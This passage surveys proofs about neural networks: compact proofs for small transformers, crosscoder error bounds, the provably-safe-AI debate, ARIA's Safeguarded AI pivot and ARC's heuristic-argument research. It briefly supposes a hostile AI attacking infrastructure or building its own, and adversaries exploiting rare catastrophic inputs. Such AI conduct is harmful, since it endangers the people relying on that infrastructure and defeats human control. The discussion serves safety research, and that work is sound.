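A Lean proof could certify particular weights by copying a verifier's case split. For the earlier two-neuron network, Lean's linarith tactic, which searches for Farkas multipliers, closes all four combinations of signs. This method does not scale well. Even after minimization, Marabou's average proof about the collision-avoidance networks contains up to 32 million numbers.

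An AI prover might do better by finding a useful lemma. For m copies of the two-neuron network, a Lean proof can bound one copy and apply the result to all of them, so it is equally short for every m. This works because the copies are identical and each has a simple bound. Training does not guarantee such structure, and when it does produce some, the prover still has to find it in the weights.

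## Proofs about small trained models and the dispute over larger ones

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structure by working out what algorithm a trained network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of this kind to give short proofs about particular trained networks. These networks were tiny, and it is disputed whether a similar approach can work for large ones.

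### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million).

The theorems state that a given network produces the correct output on at least a certain share of all inputs. A local robustness theorem covers only the inputs near one given input, but it holds for every one of them.

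Each proof consists of a program, a mathematical argument, and a record of the program's run on a particular network. The program reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The argument shows that, for any network with this design, the number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

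The simplest program tries every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Shorter proofs depend on knowing how the network works. The attention head scores each of the four numbers and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, and it depends on little else. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by 1. For the input 20, 23, 21, 5, the head puts about 90% of the weight on 23. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network outputs 23.

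One shortcut replaces each input with simpler ones that keep its largest number and its last number and fill the other places with copies of one value. For example, one of the simpler inputs for 20, 23, 21, 5 is 20, 23, 20, 5. Because the output is a weighted mixture, a network that is right on all the simpler inputs must also be right on the original. The number of cases is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The program also computes each intermediate result shared between cases only once. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

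Still shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. For example, one worst-case calculation can cover all the numbers well below the largest, because the head gives them little weight. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this approach, for a total of 102 strategies, some of which are shown in the table. "Unexplained dimensions" is an estimate of how many free parameters are still needed to describe the network if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct.

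| Strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified matrices | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2²² | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |

For comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right on 6.1% of inputs. The bound in the last row guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million.

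The averaging trick doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Suppose two parts of a network contribute −10y and +10y to the right answer's margin over the wrong ones, where y lies between 0 and 1. The contributions always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each separately gets −10 + 0 = −10. The trick moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before the proof takes the worst cases, which recovers the true value of 0.

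### What the explanation contributes

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm from one network and confirmed that all 151 use it, so the same strategies gave proofs for every network without a new search. They also checked the method on 604 more networks trained on inputs of other lengths. A blind search through proofs with millions of steps would have almost no chance of finding one of these proofs. They resemble Pudlák's refutation, which is easy to write down given a satisfying assignment.

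However, the shorter proofs establish weaker statements. Automatability compares search time with the length of the shortest proof of a fixed statement, and the study's only proof of the networks' exact accuracy checks every input.

A more accurate explanation gives a better bound. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. One pattern, in which the scores rise steadily along every row, accounts for nearly the whole table and is about 620 times as strong as the next. Proofs that keep only this pattern and bound the rest tended to prove higher accuracy for networks in which it was more dominant, even though the proofs were equally long.

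The main obstacle was unexplained error. The table of scores is a product of several matrices, each of which also has one main pattern. Simplifying each matrix separately would shorten the proof further and introduce only a small error each time. But the proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the final bound useless. Similarly, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 100.

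Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but would make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues speculate that networks often have no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, there may be no short proof either, and a better search would not help.

### Comparing explanations and generating proofs

Proofs can also help researchers choose between competing explanations. Researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine elements of a finite group, such as rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a third account and turns the rival explanations into proofs that bound the networks' accuracy. The new account leads to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test more generally, because a tight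 bound shows that an explanation is accurate and a short proof shows that it is simple.

In all this work, people had to design a proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features, few of which are active at a time. The proof bounds the gap between the model's activity and this description layer by layer:

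εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the error bound at layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, and tₗ is the error added by predicting the layer's output from the features. With K = 2 and t = 0.1 at every layer, the bound reaches 102 after ten layers, so small errors compound here too.

Part of t arises because features interact. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but handling the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The proof approximates each neuron using only its largest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for on average 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in the description's error, and to 92% with a 25%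 increase.

Certified training changes a network to make proofs about it easier, whereas this penalty changes only the description of the network. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of ReLU-type neurons but still vacuous for the whole model, which has about 4,000 times as many weights as the networks of Gross and colleagues.

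### Provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a different use of proofs. They want AI to design software and machines together with proofs that the designs are safe, so that humans only need to check the proofs. As with AI provers in mathematics, the AI does not have to be trustworthy.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program for the same algorithm. A proof in a verification language then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Extending this proof to the network would require also proving that the network and the program always agree, though users could avoid that step by running the program instead.

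Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the hard part is modeling the world, not finding proofs. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and nobody has a good enough model for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A prover would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

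Verified software solves only part of such a problem. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Users also need to know that a proof describes the system they are using, and they have no direct way to check this for a chatbot on a remote server.

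Omohundro agreed with most of these points in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* but concluded that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also argued that known physics covers all ordinary phenomena and that each branch of engineering has formal models. Another commenter answered that nobody can derive even the freezing of water from fundamental physics without using observations of water. Where such derivations are missing, engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins.

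Some of the disagreement concerns what the proposals promise. One commenter said that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version, since one proposed guarantee was only that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee is much easier to state than "no harmful DNA", but it is also weaker because it might not cover a new pathogen.

A further exchange shows that this difficulty arises even when everything involved is software. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, we would have to specify the forbidden effects on every system the program might reach, and we don't know what those effects are.

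The two sides barely disagree about whether AI can find proofs. Dickson accepts that AI will help with theorem proving, and Omohundro cited forecasts, since borne out by the record of AI provers, that it would reach the level of a human PhD by 2026. Designing systems for verification makes short proofs more likely to exist. This works for code that an AI writes but not for the AI's own weights, which come from training. When a commenter asked whether one could prove that a brain-like system always acts safely, Omohundro replied that the goal was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. The commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

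The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

### ARIA's change of course

David Dalrymple, whose framework for "guaranteed safe AI" Dickson also criticized, launched a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

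The program has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it canceled a competition to fund a team that would have trained specialized AI, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went into open-source tools for building and checking formal models and proofs. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the May 2026 program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

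The applications now focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in December 2026, the agency is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann points to an earlier American program in which verified software components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a manned helicopter. Proofs like these used to take too much human work for large systems, and AI could reduce that work.

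ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to Dickson's objections. Still, software security avoids much of the modeling problem, because the code and many of the rules it must follow are already written down. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of the program develops ways to audit them. The thesis also lists, as an unsolved problem, how to show outsiders that a proof concerns the system they are using.

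For systems controlled by neural networks, Ammann suspects that ordinary proofs may be infeasible and suggests training a second network as a certificate. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles, and training could find such functions where people can't. For example, if a system halves x at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that x approaches 0 without following any particular path.

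Ammann expects these certificates to be much easier to check than to find. But a checker has to confirm that the quantity falls in every state, and if the certificate and the controller are both networks, this is again a claim about a network on all inputs. Checking the certificate is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as the original verification problem.

### Arguments without certainty

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with compounding errors by estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. Their funder, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), pursues this approach, which it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument would estimate the total of the 100 random errors at about 10, unless someone gave a reason for them to line up.

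ARC hopes to explain trained networks in this way because it believes surprising mathematical facts always have reasons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Such a circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

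There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of all bit strings, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program V checks such reasons and meets two conditions:

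- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

V is weaker than a proof checker because it may accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same calculation, it has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit that has the property, and there may be no further explanation of why such a circuit has it, so V also has to accept many similar circuits that lack it.

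The conjecture would be much stronger if V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P. Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, because for any formula F we can build a circuit that has P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. The circuit leaves its input unchanged when the first n bits satisfy F, and otherwise flips the last n bits. With the stronger requirement, explanations would be short proofs of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. ARC can hope that every circuit with P has a short explanation only because it allows V to wrongly accept some circuits without P.

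Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. If NP = coNP, an ordinary proof checker can serve as V, provided that fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P. A refutation would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

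### Estimating without sampling

ARC's current work has a more practical goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, with the same amount of computation, one can estimate a network's average behavior from its weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. The estimate must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

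If a network's inputs are independent standard normal variables, the weighted sum at a first-layer neuron with no bias is also normal. The neuron's average ReLU output can then be calculated without sampling, as about 0.4 times the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Deeper layers are only approximately normal, and ARC's algorithm tracks further statistics of their distributions. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this method beats sampling on wide networks with random weights.

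ARC expects trained networks to be much harder than untrained ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. ARC has also launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its algorithms for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Such estimates could help with failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the weights might still detect the risk. Unlike a robustness proof, however, it would not rule out every bad input, so an adversary who can choose the input could still cause a failure by finding one.

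ARC may also be unable to find an explanation even when one exists. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including a network, can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from running it. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it appears, instead of recovering everything from the finished weights. As with Pudlák's refutation, extra information could replace an otherwise infeasible search. ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of how to use such structure in an estimate. It has also done little recent work on defining the behavior it wants, so even an accurate estimator might measure the wrong thing.

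Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he gives a less than 50% chance. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
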